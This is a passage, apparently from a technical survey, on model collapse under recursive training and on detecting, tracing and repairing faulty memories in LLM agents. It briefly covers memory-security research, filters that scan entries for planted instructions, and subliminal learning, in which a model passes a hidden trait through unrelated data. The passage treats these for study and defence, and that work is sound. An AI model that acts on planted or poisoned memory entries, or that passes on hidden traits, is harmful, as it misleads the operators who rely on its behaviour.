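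expected variance = (1 − 1/*M*)ᵗ × original variance

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* corrects this bias, so the expected variance stays the same in every round. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero if the rounds continue indefinitely. The average stays constant because a few runs with enormous variance offset the shrinkage in the others. For example, suppose the variance rises or falls by half each round with equal probability. The average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave 75% of the original variance (1.5 × 0.5).

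Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated this 10,000 times with an unbiased estimate, 100 samples per round and a starting variance of 1. After 100 rounds, the variance was at or below 0.05 in about 10% of runs. After 500 rounds, it was that low in more than 70% of runs, but the highest variance in any run exceeded 10,000.

The mean of the curve also moves. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) shows that, with the unbiased estimate, the expected squared error of the mean after *t* rounds of *M* samples is *t*/*M* times the original variance. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the mean is typically off by about one original standard deviation. A late model can therefore produce nearly identical outputs, all close to the same wrong value.

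Larger samples help only if they grow quickly. Ott proves that the variance still collapses if the sample size grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the sample size doubles every round, the variance need not collapse. Xu and colleagues found that the sample must grow faster still when the estimates all err in the same direction, because such errors add up instead of partly cancelling out.

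### Collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text. They trained each generation on text produced by the one before and measured perplexity on real text, where a lower score means better prediction. The model trained on real text scored 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

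In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. This suggests that a modest amount of real data helps a great deal, but these models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, which may explain part of the difference.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In those experiments, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep everything. They used linear regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several inputs, and assumed that each generation adds the same amount of data with fresh random noise. If *c* is the expected error of the model trained on real data alone, the error of the *n*th model is

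with replacement: *c* × *n*

with accumulation: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of *c*. In the last column, each generation trains only on the previous model's output, but the data set grows as large as it would with accumulation.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation | Replacement with growing data sets |
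|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.19 |

With replacement, each model carries over all the earlier noise and adds its own at full strength. If the data accumulate instead, those from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, so their noise moves the estimate by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The last column shows that a larger data set helps, but the error still grows without limit unless the older data stay in it.

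But accumulation doesn't correct the first error. Noise in the original data accounts for 1 of the total of 1.55 at generation 10, while noise from the second round accounts for 0.25 and noise from the tenth for 0.01. Every later data set comes from a model that had already learned the first error, so adding more of them can't average it away, much as four copies of a wrong note add no evidence. In this setting at least, early errors do more lasting damage than late ones.

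Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories, using stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the "real" data. Error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Models that generated molecular structures showed a similar contrast. Models that generated faces still got worse when data accumulated, though more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

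*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. But it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and the model collapses arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

### Adding fresh data

Keeping the original data limits the damage, but new real data can make old errors fade. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied this for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. If a fraction *α* of each generation's training data is fresh, the contribution of an error from *m* generations ago shrinks by a factor of about

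(1 − *α*)²ᵐ

After ten generations, about 12% of an error's contribution remains with 10% fresh data, and less than a millionth remains with 50%. The formula applies when each generation's own training error is small. These new errors keep the total from reaching zero. In a test on simulated data, the output after 20 generations was widely scattered with 10% fresh data, moderately spread with 50% and stable with 90%.

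Developers can get more from fresh data if they know which data are fresh. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, considered a developer who collects new real data every round but can't keep the old data, perhaps for privacy reasons. Let *k* be the amount of real data divided by the amount of synthetic data. For estimating a mean, the best constant weight for the real data is

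*w* = (√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*) / 2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 62%. With ten times as much synthetic data, it is 27%, whereas mixing the data without labels would give the real data a weight of 9%. In that ten-to-one case, by the paper's formula, the best weight reduces the long-run error to 27% of the error from using the latest real data alone, compared with 52% for the unlabelled mixture. Synthetic data help with either weighting because they carry information from earlier rounds of real data, but the developer has to be able to tell real data from synthetic data to get the full benefit.

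*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if there is a path to it from a model without stable sources of data. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data relies on stable sources.

### Checking synthetic data

Another remedy is to filter the synthetic data before training on them. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second model, the verifier, selected the most realistic 10% of the generated digits for retraining. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached a quality score of 21.17, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly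 on all 60,000 images. Without the verifier, quality deteriorated badly, and with weak verifiers it soon stopped improving or got worse.

The verifier brings in outside information, but also its own mistakes. For linear regression, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated filtering can draw the model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the correct value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at −2 moves to −0.5, then 0.25, then about 0.63, and on towards 1. Its error falls for two rounds and then rises, so a developer who tested it only after the second round would conclude that the filter was working.

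Yi and colleagues also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries, keeping only the 12.5% closest to human-written references. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, it neither improved nor clearly declined over 15 rounds, so retraining on unfiltered output doesn't always cause rapid collapse.

### The dispute over collapse

Researchers disagree about the danger partly because they use the term "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. The term can also mean the loss of variety, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of material unlike anything in the real data. In one experiment with accumulating data, an image generator's error doubled by the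 fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions. Developers don't delete the internet after training a model, and their data sets have been growing and improving. Time matters too. When a model simply reproduces the proportions in its data, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to

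*D* × log *N*

where *D* is the number of examples per generation and *N* is the number of equally common outcomes at the start. With as much text as the internet holds, this would take trillions of generations. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect no catastrophic failure, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, possibly at the expense of minority groups. This is partly a judgement about which papers are realistic, and two of the authors also worked on the accumulation study.

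Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic, describing collapse as inevitable without real data, possible with even a small proportion of synthetic data, and generally irreversible. The first claim fits the results for replacement. The second is most plausible if any increase in error counts as collapse. Collapse is reversible if developers have kept the original data, since they can use it to train a new model. For large models, gradual loss of rare cases seems a more realistic concern than general failure.

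### What carries over to agent memory

An agent with a memory store runs a similar loop, although its weights stay fixed. The remedies for model collapse have rough counterparts for such agents.

| Training a series of models | Maintaining a memory store |
|---|---|
| New data replace old data | A model rewrites its lessons and discards the sources |
| New data accumulate beside the original data | The store keeps raw records |
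| Each round includes fresh real data | The agent makes new observations, such as running a test |
| A verifier filters synthetic data | A check decides which entries to save |

The puzzle experiments are consistent with the contrast between replacing data and accumulating it. Rewriting left GPT-5.4 with a single lesson, which resembles the loss of variety in model collapse. The long timescale that protects large models gives little reassurance about agent memory, because a store may hold only a few dozen lessons and an agent may rewrite them hundreds of times.

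But accumulation is less reliable in memory than in linear regression. The regression result assumes that the original data are right on average and that later rounds add only random noise. When Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent stored every attempt, most of the examples it accumulated were bad.

Retrieval also changes how much influence a single error has. In regression, each round of data influences the estimate in proportion to its share of the total, so a growing data set dilutes later errors. If only one of the 1,000 entries in a memory store concerns the refund test, that entry is 0.1% of the store, but the agent may retrieve it every time it works on refunds. Adding 9,000 entries about other subjects would not reduce its influence. Retrieval can also help the operator, because a single correction can reach every task that needs it.

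The errors also differ. Random noise partly cancels out over many measurements, but if an agent writes a note blaming the server for a bug in the code, the mistake doesn't cancel out when the note is copied. Several sessions running on the same model may also misread the evidence in the same way, which is closer to the biased estimates that Xu and colleagues found so damaging. But someone can find and correct a false statement, which is an advantage over lost variety.

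A raw record also differs slightly from real training data because it mixes observations, such as the output of a test, with the agent's own interpretations. In the payment case, "the test failed, then passed" is an observation, and "the server is flaky" is an interpretation. The work of He and colleagues suggests labelling the two so that a model can give observations more weight when it writes lessons.

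Fresh observations help only if they are relevant to the error. The fresh fraction *α* is zero for the refund test that the payment agent skips, no matter how many other tests it runs, and under the formula for diffusion models an old error would never fade. Running the skipped test occasionally would supply fresh evidence, but a developer can't use the formula to work out how often to run it.

None of these theorems covers an agent that retrieves written entries while its weights stay fixed. Ott's "context collapse", the deterioration of a model's context during long generations, is closer to this case because it involves no retraining. The mathematics of model collapse is most useful as a source of ideas to test on agents. Emptying a fixed-weight agent's store also returns it to its original abilities, because its weights haven't changed.

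### Training the next model on agent logs

That fallback disappears if developers use the logs of one generation of agents to train the next model. The agents' mistakes can then enter the new model's weights, creating a form of the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. A model trained on the payment agent's logs might learn to skip intermittent failures in other projects too, and deleting the original note would not change that model. Chatbots that reproduce a flaw from a public code snippet may have learned it in a similar way.

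Developers would probably filter the logs first, for example by keeping only successful tasks. The filter would then act as the verifier and pass on its errors, such as accepting sessions that skipped the refund test. By Yi and colleagues' reasoning, the model could improve for several generations while moving closer to the filter's flawed definition of success.

Removing visible mistakes from the logs might not be enough. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. One model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on those data came to prefer owls too, but only when both had started from the same base model. Successive models from one developer might meet that condition. The experiments covered one round of training, so it is unclear whether such traits persist over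 several generations.

Agent logs may be safer to train on than text a model generates on its own, because they contain real error messages, test results and corrections from users. They would also normally be only part of the training data. The experiments on model collapse used ordinary text, images and simulated numbers, so they don't show how quickly mistakes from agent logs would spread or how much of the training data could safely come from logs.

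## Detecting faulty memories

A developer can look for a faulty entry before an agent saves it, when an agent is about to use it, or after a task has gone wrong. An early check can prevent more damage, but the developer has less evidence then. When the payment agent saved its note about the refund test, it had seen one failure and one pass. Months later, the developer might also have complaints from customers whose refunds never arrived.

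### Filtering entries before storage

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 memory entries, 100 of which are wrong. A filter that catches 90% of the wrong entries and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones will admit 10 wrong entries and 810 right ones. Only 1.2% of the stored entries are then wrong, but the filter has also rejected 90 right ones. If it catches only half of the wrong entries and still rejects 10% of the right ones, 50 of the 860 stored entries are wrong, or 5.8%.

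A filter that uses a model to review memory notes can be much less useful when that model shares the blind spots of the model that wrote them. For example, a model that took one successful rerun as proof that a server was unreliable may accept the same reasoning when it reviews the note.

A filter's benefit also depends on how often the agent is wrong. The health-records agent that stored every attempt was wrong on about 870 of every 1,000 tasks. The better of these two filters would admit 87 of the wrong answers and 117 of the 130 right ones, so 43% of the stored answers would still be wrong.

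Tests are the most dependable filter for entries that a computer can check. An agent can run a saved script, or try a saved installation recipe on a clean machine. This takes computing time, and someone has to write a test that covers the right thing. But no simple test can check a statement such as "the server causes the failure".

People can detect faulty memories using knowledge that is missing from the agent's records, such as that an engineer replaced the server last month. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) explains that the owners of a code repository can review and delete its stored memories at any time. Such a review happens after storage, so an entry can affect work before anyone has looked at it. Reviewing 1,000 entries at 30 seconds each would also take more than eight hours.

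A model can review entries much faster. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) describes A-MAC, a system that scores each proposed memory on its usefulness, confidence, novelty, recency and type before admitting it. The note about the refund test would score well on at least novelty and recency. Model judges helped the health-records agent but not the driving agent.

### The limits of scanning for suspicious text

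Some filters look for signs of danger in the text of an entry, such as an instruction to reveal a password. This takes little computation, because the filter reads each entry once and needs no other evidence. But an honest mistake seldom looks suspicious. "The refund test fails because the server is unreliable" looks as ordinary as "the refund test fails because of a timing bug", and finding out which is true requires checking the server and the code. Nor can a filter search for a new mistake the way researchers scan code bases for a known flaw, because nobody has described the mistake yet.

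Small distortions are especially hard to catch this way. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that a group of slightly biased memories can change an agent's behaviour long before any one of them sets off a safety classifier. They also describe a test in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. A filter that checks only the note can't detect that a "probably" was dropped. Comparing the note with the conversation could reveal the change, but only if the system has kept the conversation.

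### Checking entries against the current code

An entry that was correct when one agent saved it can be wrong by the time another agent reads it, so some systems check entries again before use. Copilot's memory stores each fact about a repository with citations to the lines of code that support it. In an example from GitHub, the code review agent notices that a version number has to match in three files and saves this fact with the three locations.

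An agent that later reads the fact is instructed to check those locations before relying on it. If the code contradicts the fact or a location doesn't exist, the agent is encouraged to save a corrected version.

GitHub considered a separate service that would regularly remove duplicate, conflicting and outdated memories. It decided that this would be complicated and expensive at its scale, and that agents would still need to check memories when reading them, because two branches of a project can contain different code. Checking citations takes only a few file reads, and GitHub measured no significant delay.

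GitHub tested the system by planting false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in all test cases, but doesn't say how many cases there were. In another test, agents built up memories from older tasks, and GitHub deliberately included many from abandoned branches. With these memories, the code review agent's precision (the share of the problems it reported that were real) rose by 3%, and its recall (the share of real problems it found) rose by 4%. In everyday use, developers gave positive feedback on 77% of its comments with memory and 75% without.

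The planted facts were relatively easy to catch because their citations did not support them. An entry that cites the right code but draws the wrong conclusion is harder to catch. The note about the refund test could cite the test file, which does contain the test, but nothing in that file shows whether the server was at fault. The other results compare agents with memory to agents without it, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from checking.

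### Separating possible conflicts from confirmed ones

Sometimes a change makes an entry wrong even though nobody mentions the entry. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of agents, where one agent leaves for a while and the others keep working. Suppose the absent agent had saved a travel plan. If the team books another hotel, the new booking explicitly replaces the old one, but a change of destination also makes the saved train recommendation useless, although nobody has mentioned trains.

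The TRACE system looks for such conflicts in two steps when the agent returns. A broad scan first lists later events that might undermine a saved item. A verifier then examines each pair of item and event, along with their sources, and decides whether the event invalidates the item for the current task. This check keeps the system from discarding a valid train booking just because a later message also mentions trains. The scan saves work by limiting the verifier to plausible pairs, but the verifier never sees a conflict that the scan misses.

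Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on part of STALE, a benchmark in which later events make older information wrong without an explicit correction. The table shows overall accuracy for TRACE and the best of five simpler methods.

| Model | Best simpler method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

When the researchers removed the check for unstated conflicts, accuracy with Qwen fell to 26.5%, so this check accounts for most of the gain. On another benchmark, where updates explicitly replaced older information, TRACE did not consistently improve results. An ordinary memory store can handle those updates by keeping the latest version.

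In a smaller comparison on STALE, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per episode, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods. CUPMem, a system that revises its memory as new information comes in, was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%) but used four times as many tokens as TRACE did. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% for the shortest absences to 43.3% for the longest, while its token use doubled.

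TRACE requires each item to have a recorded source but doesn't establish that the source was right, so a note that was wrong from the start can pass if no later event conflicts with it.

### Finding the entry behind a failure

Task failures are an imperfect guide to harmful memories, though they do give an operator a reason to suspect the entries the agent used. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs in which agents with one of three memory systems worked on 500 software problems. A judge model compared each retrieved entry with what the agent could already see, then checked whether the entry had influenced the agent's later actions.

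The judge found harmful use of memory in only 16 runs, and 5 of those still succeeded, so investigating only failures would have missed them. Of the runs where memory helped, 23.2% failed anyway. Most retrieved entries were irrelevant, and agents ignored more than half of the relevant ones, so an entry's presence in the input is weak evidence that it caused a failure. The judge had access to the correct solutions, and its verdicts describe what seemed to happen, not what would have happened without the entry.

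To find out what would have happened, an operator can remove the entry and run the task again. The effect of the entry is then

effect = success rate with the entry − success rate without it

A memory entry is harmful if the agent does better without it. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes a test of this kind, using 16 simulated household tasks on which an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo had got stuck. The researchers reran each task, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on its first attempt that had taken it seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14. Memory was clearly holding the agent back on two tasks, but most of the tasks were too hard for it.

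Removing a memory can't reveal harm on a task that the agent would fail anyway. The comparison also has to hold everything else constant. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) does this by having the same model answer a question with and without the memory, keeping the surrounding text identical.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests memories in this way before an agent relies on them. Useful memories raised the task score by an average of 0.307, while harmful ones lowered it by 0.033 and irrelevant ones by 0.009. Random variation between runs could easily hide the small difference between harmful and irrelevant memories.

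The main drawback is the number of runs. Testing 1,000 entries by removing them one at a time, with ten runs each, would take 10,000 runs plus a baseline. Testing only the entries that were in the input for the failed task would take far fewer. But this test may miss an entrenched error. If five notes list the server as the cause, removing any one of them leaves the other four, so each note appears harmless. An operator would have to know that the five notes were related and remove them all together.

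### Why success rates can mislead

A cheaper method is to use existing logs. Simsek proposes a score called Memory Worth, which in its simplest form is

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

counted over the tasks in which the agent retrieved the entry. It needs only two counters per entry and no extra runs.

The score can be badly wrong if an agent retrieves some entries mainly for hard tasks. Suppose a lesson about currency conversion doubles the success rate on hard payment tasks, and the agent never needs it for easy ones.

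| Tasks | Succeeded with the lesson | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Easy | – | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| All | 32 of 80 (40%) | 94 of 120 (78%) |

In the overall figures, the lesson seems to lower the success rate by 38 percentage points. An operator who trusted those figures would delete one of the most useful entries in the store. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's analysis of lesson histories has the same weakness.

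Simsek measured the problem in a simulation where the true usefulness of each entry was known. When the agent retrieved entries at random, the correlation between an entry's score and its true usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 tasks. When the agent retrieved a group of useful specialist entries only for hard tasks, the correlation fell to −0.33, so better entries tended to get worse scores. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, which is still weak.

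Scoring also has trouble distinguishing entries that are always retrieved together. In a simulation, Simsek paired an entry whose true usefulness was 0.90 with one whose true usefulness was 0.05. When the agent always retrieved both, each scored about 0.49. Their scores did not separate clearly until the agent retrieved the useful entry alone in about 30% of the tasks.

Logs also can't show the effect of an entry that the agent has never retrieved. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) points out that adding or deleting such an entry changes nothing, so its estimated effect is zero whether it is useful, harmful or irrelevant. On two benchmarks of long conversations, 54% and 67% of the memories needed to answer the questions had an estimated effect of zero for this reason.

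One proposed method reserves a few places in the model's input for randomly chosen memories. As in a medical trial, random assignment separates a memory's effect from the difficulty of the tasks it is usually retrieved for. The benefit was modest. Given one memory needed to answer the questions and one that was not, the method's estimates of their effects ranked the needed one higher 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the earlier method and 50% for guessing. The random memories also take up space that could hold more relevant ones.

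### Tracing an error through the stages of memory

A developer can look for the stage at which the information went wrong instead of testing entries one by one. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants that hold long conversations containing text and images, divides memory into four stages: the assistant writes a record, updates it by merging it with later information, retrieves it for a question, and answers.

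In one test, an assistant built on a small model answered 467 of 1,711 questions incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues replaced the output of each stage with a correct version and checked whether the answer became right. This identified the source of 394 failures. Retrieval caused 34% of them, writing 18% and updating 10%, while 38% began at the answering stage.

They then planted known errors to see how far each one spread. A distortion replaced a fact in a record with a plausible wrong value, and an omission removed the fact. As a control for each error, they only reordered the sentences of the same record, because any change to the memory can alter later output by chance. The table shows the results for the two most common types of error in stored records.

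| | Distortion (133 cases) | Omission (130 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Error still in memory at the end of the dialogue | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers after the planted error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong answers that cited the altered record | 97% | 62% |

Most distortions survived all later updates, and nearly every wrong answer they caused came with an apparently valid citation. Someone who only compared these answers with their cited sources would have approved them. Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other record or image contained the right fact, but by only 10 points when one still did.

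MemDoctor, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, has the assistant's own model look for the source of an error. It works backward from the answer:

1. It lists the facts that the question requires and looks for each one in the retrieved records. If they are all there but lead to a different answer, the answering stage is at fault.
2. If a fact is missing, it searches records that ranked too low for retrieval. Finding the fact there points to the retrieval stage.
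3. It then searches earlier versions of the records. If an old version has the fact and the current one doesn't, an update lost it.
4. If no version states the fact correctly, the error began when the assistant wrote the record.

The system accepts a claim about a fact's location only if it can find the fact there. This makes it harder for the model to invent an explanation.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 247 failures caused by planted errors. They gave the model up to five rounds and told it after each one if its answer was still wrong. The model named the right stage in at least one round in 67% of all cases and 57% of distortion cases. These figures are generous, because any round counted and there were only four stages. When it wasn't told that its answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two thirds of the distortion cases, because the altered record supported the answer.

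Ordinary use provides no such feedback, so MemDoctor has to check every answer, which adds model calls to every question. In the full test without feedback, it corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right answers wrong.

### Tracing the exact operation

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace a failure to the exact operation that caused it, such as an update to one record. The method records every operation in a graph that shows what information went in, what came out and where it went next. It then looks for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later step had worked properly. Deng and colleagues don't rerun the later steps, because this would take too much computation and those steps might fail for other reasons.

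A model starts with the messages that seem most relevant to the question and its correct answer, then follows the information forward through the graph. In another version, it searches the text of all the operations. The researchers tested both versions, along with a baseline that gave the model the log as plain text, on 160 real failures from four memory systems. Human annotators had identified the cause of each failure. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

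| Method | Right type of error | Right operation | Tokens per failure | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log as plain text | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| Following the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| Searching the operations | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

The plain-text method left out many early operations, so it tended to pick one near the end. For two of the four systems, Mem0 and a long-context system that doesn't use retrieval, following the graph found the right operation more often than searching did. Failures in these two more often began while the system was extracting or updating memories. Overall, searching was more accurate and took much less compute, but it still picked the wrong operation more than half the time.

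These scores are low, but the task is hard. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at finding the source of failures in systems with several agents. Imperfect tracing can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's instructions to rewrite, Mem0's score on a memory benchmark rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting the instructions without this guidance lowered the score to 44.7%.

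MemTrace needs the correct answer, so it can only explain failures that someone has already found. Even a perfect trace would not show whether an entry is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any real evidence for it. Tracing can lead an operator to the note about the refund test, but someone still has to investigate the server.

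### Errors that pass every check

Errors are hardest to detect when they agree with everything else in memory. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if every record and every earlier version contains the same wrong value, that value will pass any check against memory. They conclude that finding such errors probably requires outside evidence.

The note about the refund test could become this kind of error. A model reviewing the note may agree with its reasoning, it cites a real test, and no later event contradicts it. Every session that follows the note's advice reports success, so the note has an excellent record and nobody has a failure to trace. Keeping the original log would help only if a reviewer noticed how little evidence the agent had.

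New observations could expose the mistake. Suppose the timing bug makes the refund test fail on 20% of runs. A single rerun would then pass 80% of the time even though the code is faulty, so the agent's rerun told it very little. If an engineer ran the test 20 times on a different server, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%

A failure there would be strong evidence against the note, because the original server could not have caused it. Twenty passes would suggest that the note was right.

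## Removing a faulty memory and what was derived from it

Suppose an engineer runs the refund test 20 times on a different server, sees it fail there too, and deletes the note that blamed the original server. By then a summary repeats the note, the release script skips the refund test, and a second agent has copied its advice into its own memory. Deleting the note changes none of these, so the engineer still has to find what came from it and work out which parts have some other justification.

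### Where a deleted entry survives

Lin and colleagues list places where information can outlast the entry that held it, including raw logs, summaries, lessons, shared stores, audit records and the index for similarity search, which holds numbers computed from the entry's text. A session already in progress may also have the entry in its context or in an unfinished plan. When Xiao and colleagues repaired only an assistant's memory, some of the error remained because the conversation still contained it.

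*MemCut* (2026) measured how much information survives deletion, using secrets instead of mistakes. The researchers deleted the entries in which users had disclosed 456 facts, but a model given the related entries that remained could still recover 85% to 99% of the facts. After the researchers also searched for and deleted related entries, the model could recover 48% to 86%. One system stored only the original messages, without summaries, yet about 60% of its facts could still be recovered after the second deletion because the clues were scattered across other conversations. A mistake could survive in the same way, although a model that can reconstruct a mistake won't necessarily act on it.

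Removing derived entries helps. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent repeatedly turned its work into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all. Removing the descendants required knowing exactly which skills they were, and an operator seldom knows this.

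### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists studied this problem decades before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the method to agents and summarise how it works. Each reason, called a justification, is a set of other beliefs that together support the belief. When a premise fails, the program follows the justifications and relabels the beliefs that relied on that premise.

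The program accepts a belief, marking it "in", if at least one of its justifications consists entirely of beliefs that are in. Otherwise the belief is "out". A premise, such as a direct observation, needs no justification and stays in until someone withdraws it.

In the payment case, suppose the store holds five entries, and the engineer withdraws the claim about the server.

| Entry | Justifications | Status after the withdrawal |
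|---|---|---|
| *P*: The test server fails at random | Premise, now withdrawn | Out |
| *L*: Skip the refund test | {*P*} | Out |
| *S*: A release script without the refund test | {*L*} | Out |
| *A*: The auditors require test logs | Premise | In |
| *G*: Keep the full log of every test run | {*P*}, {*A*} | In |

Removing *P* also removes the lesson *L*, which has no other justification, and then the script *S*. The guideline *G* has two justifications. The team adopted it partly to tell server failures from bugs, and that reason no longer holds, but the auditors still require the logs. Deleting everything that ever depended on *P* would have removed a guideline that the team still needs.

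The program keeps the entries that are out. If new evidence showed that the server was unreliable after all, the program could restore *P*, which would also restore the lesson and script.

A lesson's support must not depend on the lesson itself. Suppose a later session read the script and saved the entry "our standard release check leaves out the refund test", and the system then listed it as a second justification for the lesson. The lesson would support the script, the script would support the new entry, and the new entry would support the lesson, so all three could stay in after *P* was removed. A truth maintenance system avoids this by accepting only support that leads back to a premise that still holds. Agent memory needs the same protection against lessons that return through old logs.

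Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would justify it. The lesson and the script would have the label {*P*}, and the guideline would have two sets, {*P*} and {*A*}. To see what follows without *P*, the program ignores every set that contains it. An engineer who is still investigating the server could compare what the agent should do with and without *P* before withdrawing anything.

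### Minimal change

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, known as AGM after their initials. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. Under the principle of minimal change, the agent gives up no more than the new information requires. Emptying the payment project's store would break this principle because it would also remove the log guideline.

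Contraction removes a belief without asserting its opposite. Withdrawing "the server fails at random" leaves open whether the server is reliable. If the engineer also records that a timing bug causes the failures, that is new information and needs its own evidence.

Sometimes any of several small changes would remove a contradiction. Suppose the store contains two claims, that the server fails at random and that a failing server disrupts every test on it, but the engineer finds that only the refund test has ever failed. At least one of the claims is wrong, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM relies on a ranking of beliefs, from those an agent should give up first to those it should keep longest. In AGM, this ranking is called epistemic entrenchment, which is different from the entrenchment of errors in a memory store.

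Almeida and Casals point out that AGM gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from, and that exact revision can take too much computation for large collections. An agent could use provenance to build a rough ranking, giving up its own inferences before its direct observations.

### Repair with known dependencies

PACMI adapts truth maintenance to entries in ordinary language. It uses four labels instead of two, because an outdated entry can still be the right answer to a question about the past. When new evidence replaces an entry, PACMI keeps the original text in the store and marks it as superseded. It marks conclusions based on the entry as needing verification, and decisions that used those conclusions as historical.

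Wang and colleagues gave PACMI the dependency links and tested it on 100 constructed cases. Each case had six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. PACMI got 99% of the 300 questions right, and the best of the other methods, based on the memory system A-Mem, got 90% right. A-Mem links related notes but doesn't track whether they are still valid. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact.

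PACMI made 3 errors when it followed the links and 11 when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.0574). The stores were so small that the model nearly always saw the new evidence even without following them. A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a larger effect. Of the 100 questions that contained such an assumption, PACMI answered 3 incorrectly with the check and 50 without it.

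The order of repairs matters too, since an agent might use a faulty script while the system is still rebuilding it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withdrawing every affected entry at the start. It then rebuilds entries from sources that are still valid, and returns each one to use only after validating it and everything it depends on.

On two benchmarks, MemoRepair reduced exposure to invalidated memories to 0%, compared with 69.8% to 94.3% for systems that did not repair derived entries. It also recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of the valid replacements that a full rebuild would have produced, using 57% to 76% of the resources. The 0% depends on complete provenance, because the system can only be sure of withdrawing every descendant if it has a full list of them.

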